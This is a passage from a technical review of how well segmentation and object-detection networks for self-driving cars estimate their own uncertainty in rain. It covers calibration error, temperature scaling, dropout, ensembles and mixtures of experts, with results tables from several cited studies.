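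ECE can also be low because it counts every pixel equally, so large, easy areas dominate it. If pedestrians make up 1% of the pixels and the network is overconfident about them by 40 percentage points, this adds at most 0.004 to the ECE. A network with an ECE of 0.028 in rain could therefore still be seriously overconfident about pedestrians.

### Networks that spot shift and networks that spot errors

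De Jorge and colleagues also tested whether a network's average confidence could separate Cityscapes images from those of IDD and ACDC. More accurate networks did worse at this, and the best shift detector was ResNet-18, a small, old network. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that robustness to weather makes the weather harder to detect from a network's output.

They measured error detection by discarding pixels in order of confidence, least confident first, and tracking the accuracy of the rest. They scaled the result so that a random order scores 0% and a perfect order, which discards all the errors first, scores 100%. The older networks did better on Cityscapes, but the newer networks were best on ACDC.

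Under strong shift, the newer networks' uncertainty scores were better at ranking their mistakes but worse at detecting unusual images. Choosing a network by its shift AUROC would have been a poor choice for a driving system, because that network would have made more mistakes in bad weather and ranked them less well.

Differences in camera and country may also explain part of the shift AUROC in this test, because the clear images came from Cityscapes and the bad-weather ones from ACDC.

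### Pixels that people can't read either

ACDC comes with its own uncertainty test, built on the pixels that annotators couldn't label from the image alone, which Sakaridis and colleagues call invalid. A network gives each pixel a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The test sets a threshold and treats every pixel with lower confidence as predicted invalid. This counts in the network's favour if annotators also found the pixel invalid, and against it if they could label the pixel. The test repeats this for thresholds from 0 to 1 and averages the resulting IoU scores.

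A network that always reports 100% confidence never declares a pixel invalid, so its score is its ordinary mIoU. At the other extreme, the researchers supplied the annotators' own record of invalid pixels as the confidence, which gives the highest score the network's labels allow. In rain, the results were:

| Network | Always 100% confident | Softmax confidence | Annotators' record |
|---|---|---|---|
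| RefineNet | 66.4% | 62.5% | 67.9% |
| DeepLabv2 | 57.6% | 56.0% | 59.1% |
| DeepLabv3+ | 73.5% | 70.6% | 75.0% |

For all three networks, softmax confidence did worse than using no uncertainty estimate. Sakaridis and colleagues concluded that softmax is a poor proxy for confidence.

That conclusion is too strong because of how the test is scored. If a network correctly labels a readable pixel with a confidence of 0.8, the test counts the pixel as a mistake at every threshold above 0.8, which is a fifth of the thresholds. If the label is wrong, the network gets no credit for low confidence, because annotators could read the pixel. A well-calibrated network would therefore lose points for being reasonably unsure about wet pavement. Softmax confidence is poor at identifying unreadable pixels, but it may still help identify wrong labels.

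The annotators' record of unreadable pixels adds only 1.5 points in rain for each of the three networks, compared with 8 to 9 points at night. ACDC's daytime rain images have so few unreadable pixels that knowing exactly which ones they are barely helps. This supports the earlier conclusion that most of the uncertainty in rain should be epistemic. But the networks were trained on ACDC's rainy images, so the results don't show how a clear-weather network's confidence changes in rain.

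### Temperature scaling

Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling. They divide all logits by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. With *T* = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.74 instead of 0.94. The predicted label can't change, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order. Engineers choose the *T* that makes the correct labels most probable on a held-out set of labelled images.

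A temperature chosen on clear images works in rain only if predictions with the same logits are right equally often in both conditions. Consider two classes whose logits differ by 4. With *T* = 2, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4/2}} = 0.88 .$$

Suppose that 88% of such predictions are correct in clear weather, so *T* = 2 is right. If only 73% of predictions with the same logits are correct in rain, the correct temperature would be 4, but the network still uses 2 and is overconfident by 15 points. If rain only shrank the gaps between logits and left the accuracy at each gap unchanged, the network would stay calibrated, because its confidence would fall by the right amount.

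Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, measured how well such corrections carry over to corrupted images. They trained five segmentation networks on Cityscapes, averaged their logits, and fitted several calibration methods on 50 clean images. They then applied these unchanged to 400 test images, both clean and after mild or strong corruption with noise, blur, brightening, compression or fog. The corruptions did not include rain. They repeated the experiment with three random splits of the images. The table gives the ECE.

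| | Clean | Mild corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| Five networks, uncorrected | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| Five networks, temperature scaling | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| Five networks, local temperature scaling | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.063 |

Temperature scaling removed about 80% of the five networks' calibration error on clean images, but only about 40% on corrupted ones. Under strong corruption, the scaled networks were worse calibrated than the unscaled ones had been on clean images. Still, scaling never made calibration worse, so it is worth applying even if the car will drive in other weather. The error was larger near the edges of objects. A version of the ECE that weights pixels near a boundary more heavily was 0.136 for the scaled networks under strong corruption, about twice the ordinary ECE.

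More flexible calibration methods also risk changing the predicted labels. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a matrix instead of dividing them by one number, changed the labels of 3.8% of pixels on clean images and 8.1% under strong corruption. Under strong corruption, it lowered the networks' Dice score, an overlap measure similar to IoU, from 70.2% to 64.4%. The method had 420 parameters to fit on 50 images.

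Local temperature scaling, in the last row of the table, uses a small extra network to choose a separate temperature for each pixel. Kirscher and colleagues found that it did only slightly better than a single temperature. De Jorge and colleagues had found a much larger benefit on ACDC, where it greatly improved the ranking of errors and sometimes beat even a single temperature fitted on ACDC images.

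The difference may come from the extra network's input, which in de Jorge and colleagues' version included the image as well as the logits. The image mattered more under shift. A network that receives the image can learn that low contrast calls for a higher temperature, even from clean images, if some of them are dull. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly in rain.

De Jorge and colleagues also tried grouping the calibration images into 16 clusters of similar images, each with its own temperature. Each test image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. When the clusters were formed only from Cityscapes images, this barely improved calibration on ACDC, because none of the clusters resembled bad weather. Adding real images from the test conditions reliably helped, but adding copies of the Cityscapes images with changed colours or brightness did not.

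Overall ECE can rise even when calibration improves within each type of weather. Suppose a network is 80% confident in every prediction, but is right 90% of the time in sunshine and 70% in rain. With equal numbers of predictions in each condition, its overall ECE is zero. Halving the gap between confidence and accuracy in each condition changes confidence to 85% in sunshine and 75% in rain, but raises the overall ECE to 0.05. A low ECE on mixed weather can therefore hide overconfidence in rain, so researchers should report ECE for rain separately.

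Temperature scaling also does little for an alarm meant to detect errors. With two classes, a single temperature doesn't change the order of the confidences, so the error AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can shift slightly. The corrected probabilities are mainly useful to a system that combines them with other information, such as a planner weighing the downsides of braking against the chance that an object is real.

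### Objects that leave no box

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so it always gives some uncertainty value where a pedestrian stands. An object detector gives a confidence score to each box it draws, and the software discards boxes that score below a cut-off. If the detector misses the pedestrian, there is no box and therefore no uncertainty value.

Suppose a detector finds two cars and a pedestrian on a clear day, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In rain, the scores become 0.85, 0.8 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.3, the software drops the pedestrian's box, and the mean confidence of the remaining boxes rises from 0.80 to 0.825. An alarm based on mean confidence would rate the rainy frame as slightly safer than the clear one.

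Calibration error does not reveal the missed object either. All three boxes in the clear frame are correct, so precision is 100%, 20 points above the mean confidence. In rain, both remaining boxes are correct and the gap shrinks to 17.5 points. By this measure the detector has improved, although it now finds only two of the three objects.

Scores from before the cut-off retain some of the lost information. In the example, the mean of all three scores correctly falls from 0.80 to 0.62. In practice, a detector proposes many more boxes than there are objects. The camera detector in the experiment below makes 900 proposals per scene, most of which match nothing, so their mean score depends mostly on empty background. The sum of the scores is less sensitive to these background proposals and falls from 2.4 to 1.85 in the example, but it would also fall on a street with fewer people.

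Comparing frames over time may be a better check. If a tracked pedestrian disappears in the middle of the road, without reaching the edge of the image or passing behind a vehicle, the detector has probably missed them. Engineers could also use a segmentation network to look for person-shaped areas where the detector has drawn no box. Neither check helps with a pedestrian the system has never detected, and rain may hide the same person from both networks.

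### Calibrating detectors under shift

Most calibration tests for detectors use the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which compares the boxes' confidence with their precision. Because precision depends on traffic density, a detector calibrated in dense traffic will be overconfident on quiet roads, even if it detects objects equally well in both settings.

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tried to make the correction depend on how unusual each detection is. Their main detector, PETR, finds objects in three dimensions from several cameras and represents each proposal by a list of 256 numbers, called a query. They trained a model of how these queries are distributed for correctly detected objects in the training data. At test time, a query far from this distribution indicates that the proposal is unlike those the detector usually gets right, and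 the method adjusts the temperature for that box within fixed limits. They also built this signal into isotonic regression, which replaces the single temperature with a flexible rising curve that maps raw scores to corrected scores.

They trained PETR on nuScenes, fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation data and tested them on the rest. For the shifted test they used MultiCorrupt, which applies ten camera and LiDAR corruptions at three severities to nuScenes. The table shows PETR's results with each correction fitted separately for every class. It includes a location-aware error, which compares confidence with how close each box is to the true position. A box half a metre off counts as 75% right, and one two metres off counts as wrong.

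| Correction | D-ECE, clean | D-ECE, corrupted | Location-aware error, clean | Location-aware error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 24.7% | 26.9% |
| Density-aware temperature scaling | 5.8% | 9.7% | 24.2% | 25.6% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 22.9% | 24.3% |
| Density-aware isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.2% | 22.6% | 22.2% |

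Corruption raised D-ECE for every method, and the density signal reversed little of the increase. With ordinary isotonic regression, D-ECE was 4.5 points higher on corrupted data than on clean data, and adding the density signal reduced that gap by only 0.2 points. The choice of correction mattered more than the density signal. Even on corrupted data, the detector corrected with ordinary isotonic regression was better calibrated than the uncorrected detector on clean data. The density signal helped more with the location-aware error, eliminating the entire increase. The D-ECE pattern was the same for a second detector that uses LiDAR instead of cameras.

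These figures average over all the corruptions, so the effect of rain could be larger or smaller. PETR had also trained on nuScenes, which contains real rainy frames, so its training was not limited to clear weather. The results show that a signal of unfamiliarity can improve calibration under shift, though D-ECE improved only slightly.

A detector can also report uncertainty about where an object is. PETR has an extra output that gives a spread for each box's position, size and direction. Beemelmanns and colleagues checked this spread by measuring how often the true position fell inside the predicted range. A 90% range should contain the true position for about 90% of objects. The study averaged the gap between the stated and actual percentages over all levels from 0 to 100%.

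For the box's centre position, the gap without correction rose from 4.4% on clean data to 5.1% on corrupted data. With temperature scaling fitted separately for each class, it rose from 1.7% to 3.8%, and the density-aware version reached 3.5%. The stated position uncertainty therefore remained fairly accurate under corruption, but the test included only boxes that matched a real object, so missed pedestrians did not affect the result.

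## Uncertainty from repeated predictions with dropout and ensembles

A network can be confidently wrong about a rainy image. The probabilities from a single prediction don't reveal the mistake, but several predictions for the same image may, because they can differ. For example, five versions of a network might all label dry asphalt as road but disagree about a shop window's reflection on wet asphalt. That disagreement is a warning even if each version is confident in its own label. Engineers usually create the versions with Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble.

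### How engineers get several predictions

Dropout started as a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, for example 10%, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Normally, all units stay on after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers keep switching units off at random after training, run the same image through the network *T* times and average the *T* sets of probabilities. The answers vary because each pass uses a different subset of units. Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed the method in 2016, argued that it approximates a Bayesian calculation, in which many plausible settings of the network's weights contribute to the prediction.

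Engineers who use dropout have to choose what share of units to switch off. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) tried several dropout rates on one network and found that higher rates improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the same architecture several times, often five, on the same images. Each copy starts with different random weights and trains on the images in a different order, so the copies end up with different final weights. All copies then process each new image, and the software averages their probabilities.

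Dropout passes share one set of trained weights, so they explore only small variations on a single solution. Separately trained networks can reach different solutions that fit clear images equally well but behave differently in rain. Diet and colleagues give this as the reason ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well.

Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, found that segmentation networks trained on driving images from random starting weights did poorly, so they started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Because networks with the same pretraining tend to end up similar, they also varied the architecture and the way they altered the training images.

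### Ambiguity and disagreement

The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into the average entropy of the individual predictions and a remainder that measures disagreement. Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a shape in the spray is a pedestrian. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is

$$-0.5\ln 0.5 - 0.5\ln 0.5 = 0.693 .$$

The networks' own entropies are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325, which average 0.448. The total is 0.693, so the remaining 0.245, about a third, is disagreement. If all three networks had predicted 0.5, the total would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. An alarm based only on disagreement would therefore miss a shape that is completely ambiguous to all three.

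Now suppose the shape is a pedestrian and all three networks give that a probability of 0.05. The total entropy is 0.199 and the disagreement is zero. Both values would be the same if there were no pedestrian and the networks were right, so they can't reveal a mistake that all three share. Such mistakes are quite likely in rain if the networks all learned from the same clear-weather images, for reasons the next section covers.

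Averaging also changes the confidence. In the original example, the third network is 90% sure that the shape is not a pedestrian, so the individual confidences are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, an average of 0.77. The ensemble's confidence is 0.5. In general, for *M* predictions,

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k} ,$$

where $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that prediction *m* gives to class *k*. An ensemble is therefore never more confident than its members are on average. The two sides are equal when all members favour the same class, so averaging cannot reduce overconfidence in a mistake that they all make.

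Averaging predictions can only lower confidence, so it helps overconfident networks but may harm calibration in networks that are already calibrated or underconfident. Cygert and colleagues found both effects in networks trained on images from a computer game. On other images from the same game, the single networks had an average ECE of 0.002, while the five-network ensemble had a worse ECE of 0.010. On real street images from Cityscapes, the ensemble had an ECE of 0.011, compared with an average of 0.061 for the single networks.

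### Rain filters on cropped objects

Diet and colleagues tested ensembles and dropout under the same rain filters as the single networks described at the start. They trained some networks to name the object in each 256-by-256-pixel cutout and others to draw a box around it. Their ensembles had five networks, and dropout used 20 passes. Besides ConvNeXt-Tiny, they tested ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. These are ConvNeXt-Tiny's results for naming the object:

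| | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, light rain | Accuracy, heavy rain | ECE, no filter | ECE, light rain | ECE, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.8% | 85.0% | 72.9% | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| Dropout | 95.4% | 85.4% | 69.7% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Ensemble | 96.1% | 88.1% | 77.5% | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

The earlier estimate of how far confidence fell in heavy rain used the fact that the overall gap between accuracy and average confidence cannot exceed the ECE. The reason is that the ECE adds up the gaps in each bin without letting positive and negative gaps cancel:

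$$|\text{acc} - \text{conf}| = \Big|\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b| = \text{ECE}.$$

This bound gave a fall of at least 0.176 for the single network, 0.162 for the ensemble and 0.221 for dropout. Uncertainty clearly rose in heavy rain with all three methods.

The lower limit on the rise in uncertainty was much smaller for light rain. Confidence fell by at least 0.068 for the single network, 0.080 for dropout and 0.051 for the ensemble. The actual falls were probably closer to the drops in accuracy, which were between 8 and 10 points.

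The ensemble's main benefit in heavy rain was that it made fewer mistakes, mislabelling 22.5% of the cutouts compared with 27.1% for the single network. Its ECE was also less than half the single network's. In light rain, the ensemble was again more accurate, but hardly better calibrated.

In heavy rain, dropout made more mistakes than the single network but had a slightly lower ECE, so it would look like an improvement on ECE alone. The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. In heavy rain the score was 0.371 for the single network, 0.388 for dropout and 0.306 for the ensemble.

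These networks were trained on 1,950 cutouts of snowy scenes as well as the rainy ones mentioned earlier. The test cutouts had a similar mix of weather, with only about half from scenes tagged as clear. The unfiltered results are therefore for ordinary mixed weather, and some cutouts with simulated rain already had real rain in them. The uncertainty of networks trained only on clear days might have risen less reliably.

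Filtered rain was also much harder than the real bad weather in the study. On 2,000 cutouts of cars and pedestrians from CADC, the Canadian winter dataset, the single network was right on 92.8% and the ensemble on 95.7%. Both had an ECE of 0.010 or less. Most of this weather was snow, so these results are weak evidence about real rain.

The networks were less well calibrated on unusual-looking objects than in rain. On familiar classes with an unusual appearance, such as concrete mixers and people sitting down, the single network was right 89.5% of the time, far more often than in heavy rain. But its ECE was 0.057, compared with 0.032 in heavy rain. The ensemble lowered the ECE on these objects only to 0.044.

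### Uncertainty about where the object is

A standard bounding-box network outputs four coordinates per box but no estimate of their uncertainty. Engineers can repeat the prediction and use the spread of the coordinates as that estimate. Diet and colleagues compared this spread with the actual errors at ten confidence levels and averaged the gaps to get an expected calibration error (ECE) for position.

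Dropout's position ECE rose from 0.171 without the filter to 0.228 in light rain and 0.296 in heavy rain. The ensemble's was 0.299 without the filter and about 0.28 in rain. The ensemble's position uncertainty was poorly calibrated in every condition, so its stable ECE is not evidence of robustness to rain.

One likely cause is that the spread measures only disagreement between the networks. Each network outputs a position with no uncertainty estimate, so there is no equivalent of a classifier's average entropy. If rain blurs the edge of a car and all five networks place it at nearly the same wrong spot, the spread will be close to zero. An extra output from each network for its own uncertainty, as in the PETR detector described earlier, would provide that estimate.

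The ensemble's advantage in box accuracy also disappeared in heavy rain. Without the filter, its boxes overlapped the true ones by 86.7% on average, compared with 85.8% for the single network. In heavy rain, the averages were 76.8% for the ensemble, 76.9% for the single network and 73.9% for dropout.

### Synthetic streets and networks that never saw rain

Simulated datasets let researchers keep all bad weather out of training. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MUAD*, generated 10,413 street images with a physics-based renderer and trained segmentation networks on 3,420 of them, all in normal weather. They tested the networks on about 600 images with medium fog, rain or snow and about 600 with strong fog, rain or snow. A third of the images in each set are night scenes.

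They compared DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network, with SegFormer-B0, a small transformer. The table gives the mIoU and the ECE.

| | mIoU, normal | mIoU, medium | mIoU, strong | ECE, normal | ECE, medium | ECE, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, single | 68.9% | 38.8% | 22.5% | 0.014 | 0.324 | 0.457 |
| DeepLabv3+, dropout | 65.3% | 42.1% | 27.7% | 0.017 | 0.259 | 0.385 |
| DeepLabv3+, ensemble | 69.8% | 42.8% | 23.9% | 0.013 | 0.244 | 0.450 |
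| SegFormer-B0, single | 69.0% | 48.7% | 30.0% | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.240 |
| SegFormer-B0, dropout | 68.6% | 45.0% | 26.6% | 0.012 | 0.076 | 0.159 |
| SegFormer-B0, ensemble | 70.0% | 49.1% | 31.7% | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.317 |

The DeepLabv3+ ensemble's confidence fell less than its accuracy in bad weather. Its calibration was almost perfect in normal weather, but its ECE reached 0.244 in medium bad weather and 0.450 in strong. Diet and colleagues' ensemble had an ECE of at most 0.02 under both rain filters and only 0.024 under their heavy fog filter. Their networks had trained on some bad weather and classified whole objects instead of pixels, and either could explain the difference.

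Changing the architecture helped more than adding networks. A single SegFormer was more accurate and better calibrated than the DeepLabv3+ ensemble in medium and strong bad weather. On these figures, a more robust network is the better choice for an engineer who can make only one improvement.

Franchi and colleagues concluded that ensembles performed best overall, while dropout seemed better on the harder images. The calibration results support the conclusion about dropout. In severe weather, dropout had the lowest ECE for both architectures, although with SegFormer it was also the least accurate method.

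In strong weather, the SegFormer ensemble had an ECE of 0.317, worse than the single network's 0.240. This is odd because averaging cannot make an ensemble more confident than its members are on average, and this ensemble had a higher mIoU than the single network. The most plausible explanation is that the ensemble's members were more overconfident than the single network. Networks that seem similar in normal weather can apparently differ a lot in strong weather, so a comparison based on one training run of each is not very reliable.

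Because the tests combine fog, rain and snow, they do not show the effect of rain alone. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *SHIFT*, did report rain separately. They generated 2.5 million annotated frames in the CARLA driving simulator, trained a segmentation network on clear daytime scenes and tested it in other conditions. Its mIoU fell from 83.6% on clear days to 54.6% in rain. They repeated the calibration test with real images from BDD100K, again training only on clear days. The ECE figures were:

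| | Simulated, clear day | Simulated, rain | Real, clear day | Real, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.033 | 0.643 | 0.096 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | 0.012 | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.118 |

In simulated rain, the ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) was about a seventh of the single network's, but the single network's values are hard to believe. In partly cloudy simulated weather, the segmentation network had an mIoU of 79.3%, which normally means that well over 90% of pixels are right. Overconfidence could then add at most about 0.1 to the ECE, yet *SHIFT* reports 0.326 for the single network. Either the network was extremely underconfident or the calculation differs from the usual one. The large advantage of ensembles and dropout in this simulation is therefore weak evidence.

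In real rain, the single network was better calibrated than dropout or the ensemble, and all three were calibrated at least as well as on clear days. The reversal would make sense if the single network was underconfident on BDD100K, because averaging lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy, which would widen the gap between them. BDD100K's rainy images are few and unreliably labelled, so small differences in the last column mean little.

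The stable ECE in real rain also doesn't prove that confidence fell by the right amount, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If a network's accuracy fell 18 points in rain while its confidence stayed the same, it could go from 10 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident with nearly the same ECE. Diet and colleagues' results don't have this problem because they include the accuracies.

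Sun and colleagues concluded that their simulated results carry over to real images because the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Averaged over all the changed conditions, the ensemble had the lowest ECE on real images, at 0.175, compared with 0.184 for the single network. This advantage comes from the night scenes, and without them the ensemble's average is higher than the single network's, at 0.131 compared with 0.122.

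Cygert and colleagues got much better results from an ensemble on the same real dataset. They trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K's mix of rain, snow, night and American streets. Their five-network ensemble had an mIoU of 56.2% and an ECE of 0.011, compared with 52.6% and 0.037 for the best single network on each measure.

Much of the improvement over a standard network came from altering the training images. A ResNet-101 network trained without special alterations had an ECE of 0.096 on BDD100K. Randomly changing brightness, contrast and colour during training lowered this to 0.051 and raised mIoU from 42.8% to 49.1%. The ensemble's members were all trained with these colour changes or with images redrawn in the style of paintings, so they were already more robust than ordinary networks.

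### Mixtures of experts under corruption

A mixture of experts is another way to combine networks. A small additional network, the gate, uses image features to set the weight of each expert's output, whereas an ordinary ensemble weights every network equally.

Pavlitska and colleagues tested whether disagreement between expert networks gives a good uncertainty score. They trained one expert on city streets and another on highways, using A2D2, Audi's driving dataset, and trained a gate to combine the two. For comparison, they averaged the same two experts without a gate and ran two dropout passes through a single network trained on both kinds of road. They applied 19 image corruptions at increasing severity. One of these, spatter, imitates splashes on the lens, but none simulates rain.

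Entropy from the plain average often had a lower ECE and Brier score on corrupted images than entropy from the mixture, but the mixture's uncertainty matched its mistakes better. Pavlitska and colleagues divided each image into patches and called a patch uncertain if its uncertainty score exceeded a threshold. With the mixture, badly labelled patches were more often uncertain, and certain patches were more often right, than with the plain average.

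They also measured the share of patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, averaged over thresholds. With disagreement as the score, the mixture got 93.2%, dropout 84.8% and the plain average 78.0%. But a useless score can do well on this measure, because if most patches are accurate, a score that is almost always low will count nearly all of them as accurate and certain. Dropout got a higher result than the plain average even though its disagreement flagged at most 14% of the inaccurate patches at any threshold, while the plain average flagged up to 77%. The mixture's 93.2% is therefore hard to interpret.

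The plain average was also a weak baseline, because it gave a network trained only on highways equal weight on city streets. In a deep ensemble, every network trains on all the data. When Pavlitska and colleagues gave all the experts the same kind of Cityscapes training, the mixture lost its advantage. On uncorrupted images, ECE was 0.017 for a five-network ensemble, 0.020 for the mixture of five and 0.018 for dropout. The ensemble was also slightly more accurate than the mixture.

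The entropy of the gate's weights, which measures how undecided the gate is, was almost the same on familiar scenes as on a set of ambiguous road scenes missing from the training data, so it gave little warning of unusual conditions. There is also no particular reason to expect a gate trained only on clear city streets and highways to be less decisive in rain.

### What the extra predictions cost

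An ensemble of *M* networks needs *M* training runs and *M* times the computation and memory of one network. Dropout needs only one network in memory but runs it *T* times. Diet and colleagues used 20 passes for dropout and five networks for the ensemble, so dropout took four times as many passes, but they did not report running times.

A car has little time to make repeated predictions. If one pass takes 30 milliseconds and the camera delivers ten frames a second, there are 100 milliseconds to process each frame. Five networks run one after another would take 150 milliseconds, and 20 dropout passes would take 600. Running them in parallel saves time but needs more hardware.

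Extra dropout passes may not help. Pavlitska and colleagues tried up to 20 passes on their segmentation network and saw no improvement in calibration over two.

Applying dropout only near the end of the network is much cheaper, because the early layers then have to run only once. If the repeated part accounts for a share *h* of the computation, the total cost in full passes is

$$1 + (T-1)\,h .$$

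With 20 passes and *h* = 0.05, this comes to 1.95 passes instead of 20.

The best place for dropout depends on the task. Diet and colleagues found that a single dropout layer after ConvNeXt-Tiny's feature extractor worked well for classifying objects in rain, while dropout throughout the final layers made classification clearly less robust. For predicting box positions, the same placement gave poor uncertainty estimates, and dropout just before the output worked better. A detector does both tasks, so it would need a different dropout arrangement for each output.

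Ensembles are more practical with small networks. EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million weights and ResNet-50 has 25.6 million, so five copies of EfficientNet-B0 take about as much memory as one ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B0 was also more robust than ResNet-50 in Diet and colleagues' tests.

Pavlitska and colleagues describe mixtures of experts as an efficient alternative to ensembles, but their design needs at least as much computation as a two-network ensemble because both experts process every image and the gate adds a little more work. Other mixtures save computation by running only some of their experts for each input.

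Engineers can also transfer some of an ensemble's accuracy to a single network. Cygert and colleagues used their ensemble to label BDD100K images, then trained a single network further on the labels in which the ensemble was most confident. The single network's mIoU rose from 49.1% to 54.2%, compared with 51.4% when it trained on labels it had produced itself. This method requires images from the new conditions but no human labels. Because the car then runs only one network, it can't measure disagreement between networks, and the team did not report how well calibrated the new network was.

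### Mistakes that more networks do not remove

Ensembles can rank errors better in bad weather without reducing them. Franchi and colleagues also tested networks that estimate the distance to every pixel, using three networks for the ensemble and eight passes for dropout. Each network in the ensemble estimated both the distance and its own uncertainty. To measure ranking, Franchi and colleagues discarded the most uncertain pixels first and compared the remaining error with the error left when pixels are discarded in a perfect order.

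In normal weather, the gap between the actual and the perfect ranking of errors was about 10% of the typical error for one such network and 9% for the ensemble. In severe weather, the gap grew to 23% for the single network and 16% for the ensemble, so the ensemble ranked errors better mainly in bad weather. However, the ensemble's typical error rose from 3.2 to 7.5 metres, only slightly below the single network's 7.7. Dropout's typical error rose only to 6.3 metres, though it ranked its errors less well than the ensemble did.

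Bad weather also makes uncertainty scores worse at distinguishing unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. Franchi and colleagues kept nine kinds of object, including cows, bicycles and food stands, out of the training images and tested whether the networks were more uncertain about them than about familiar objects. For the SegFormer ensemble, the chance that an unfamiliar pixel got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one was 88% in normal weather, 69% in medium bad weather and 59% in strong bad weather, where 50% is guessing. Dropout scored 77% in medium bad weather and 70% in strong. A single SegFormer also did better than the ensemble in medium bad weather, at 74%.

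A likely reason is that rain makes the networks less certain about familiar objects, so their uncertainty about a cow on the road no longer stands out. TrustLoRA described this difficulty with familiar objects under covariate shift. Disagreement between networks doesn't solve it, because networks trained in clear weather may disagree about a wet car as much as about a cow.

It is also unclear how well disagreement detects rain. These experiments measured accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar objects, but none reported how often a rainy image has higher disagreement than a clear one. A calibrated ensemble should at least become less confident in heavy rain, as Diet and colleagues' ensemble did. Finding out whether disagreement rises steadily as rain gets heavier requires tests at several rain intensities, such as the CARLA simulator study discussed later with the distance-based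 scores.

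## Why confidence can stay high as images degrade

A network's confidence depends on the gaps between its logits, not on how much of the scene the camera can see, so it can stay high when the camera sees less. The last layer of a classifier, often called the head, computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that earlier layers computed from the image. The weights are learned separately for each class.

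Suppose a classification head distinguishes cars, pedestrians and buses, and a car on a clear day gets logits of 6, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.976 for the car. If rain halves every feature, the logits become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.821. But if the wet road reflects the car's headlights and strengthens a feature that responds to pairs of lights, the logits might become 7, 1 and 1. The probability would then rise to 0.995, although the image is no easier to read.

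Rain can lower a model's confidence by weakening the evidence in an image, but it can also add false evidence that raises confidence. When both happen in one frame, the model can make a confident mistake. Suppose an image of a pedestrian produces logits of 6 for pedestrian, 2 for bus and 1 for car. If rain halves them to 3, 1 and 0.5, and reflections from nearby headlights then add enough to the car logit, the model will confidently classify the pedestrian as a car.

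| Added to the car logit | Predicted label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pedestrian | 0.82 |
| 2.5 | Pedestrian and car tied | 0.47 |
| 4 | Car | 0.80 |
| 6 | Car | 0.97 |

Confidence is lowest at the tie and rises again once the false evidence outweighs the true evidence. In the last row it is almost as high as on the clear day, but the label is wrong. An alarm based on confidence would flag the moderate reflection but miss the strong one. Uncertainty therefore need not rise steadily as rain gets worse.

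### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that false certainty is unavoidable for a common type of network if the input moves far enough. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks built from ReLUs, convolutions and ordinary pooling divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the pixel values *x* plus a constant:

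$$f(x) = Vx + a .$$

If we multiply the whole image by a growing factor α, the scaled image eventually stays in a single region, where the logits change linearly with α. One class's logit grows faster than the others, so its lead increases without limit and its probability approaches 1. The proof covers almost every starting image and requires that no two rows of *V* are identical in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

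If two classes have logits 2α + 1 and α + 5, the second class has a probability of 0.95 at α = 1. The classes tie at α = 4, and the first class has a probability of 0.998 at α = 10. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this return to high confidence. With *T* = 2, the first class reaches 0.998 at α = 16.

These assumptions hold only partly for rainy driving images. Many camera networks use ReLUs, but the proof doesn't cover transformers, whose attention layers multiply features together. More importantly, pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images.

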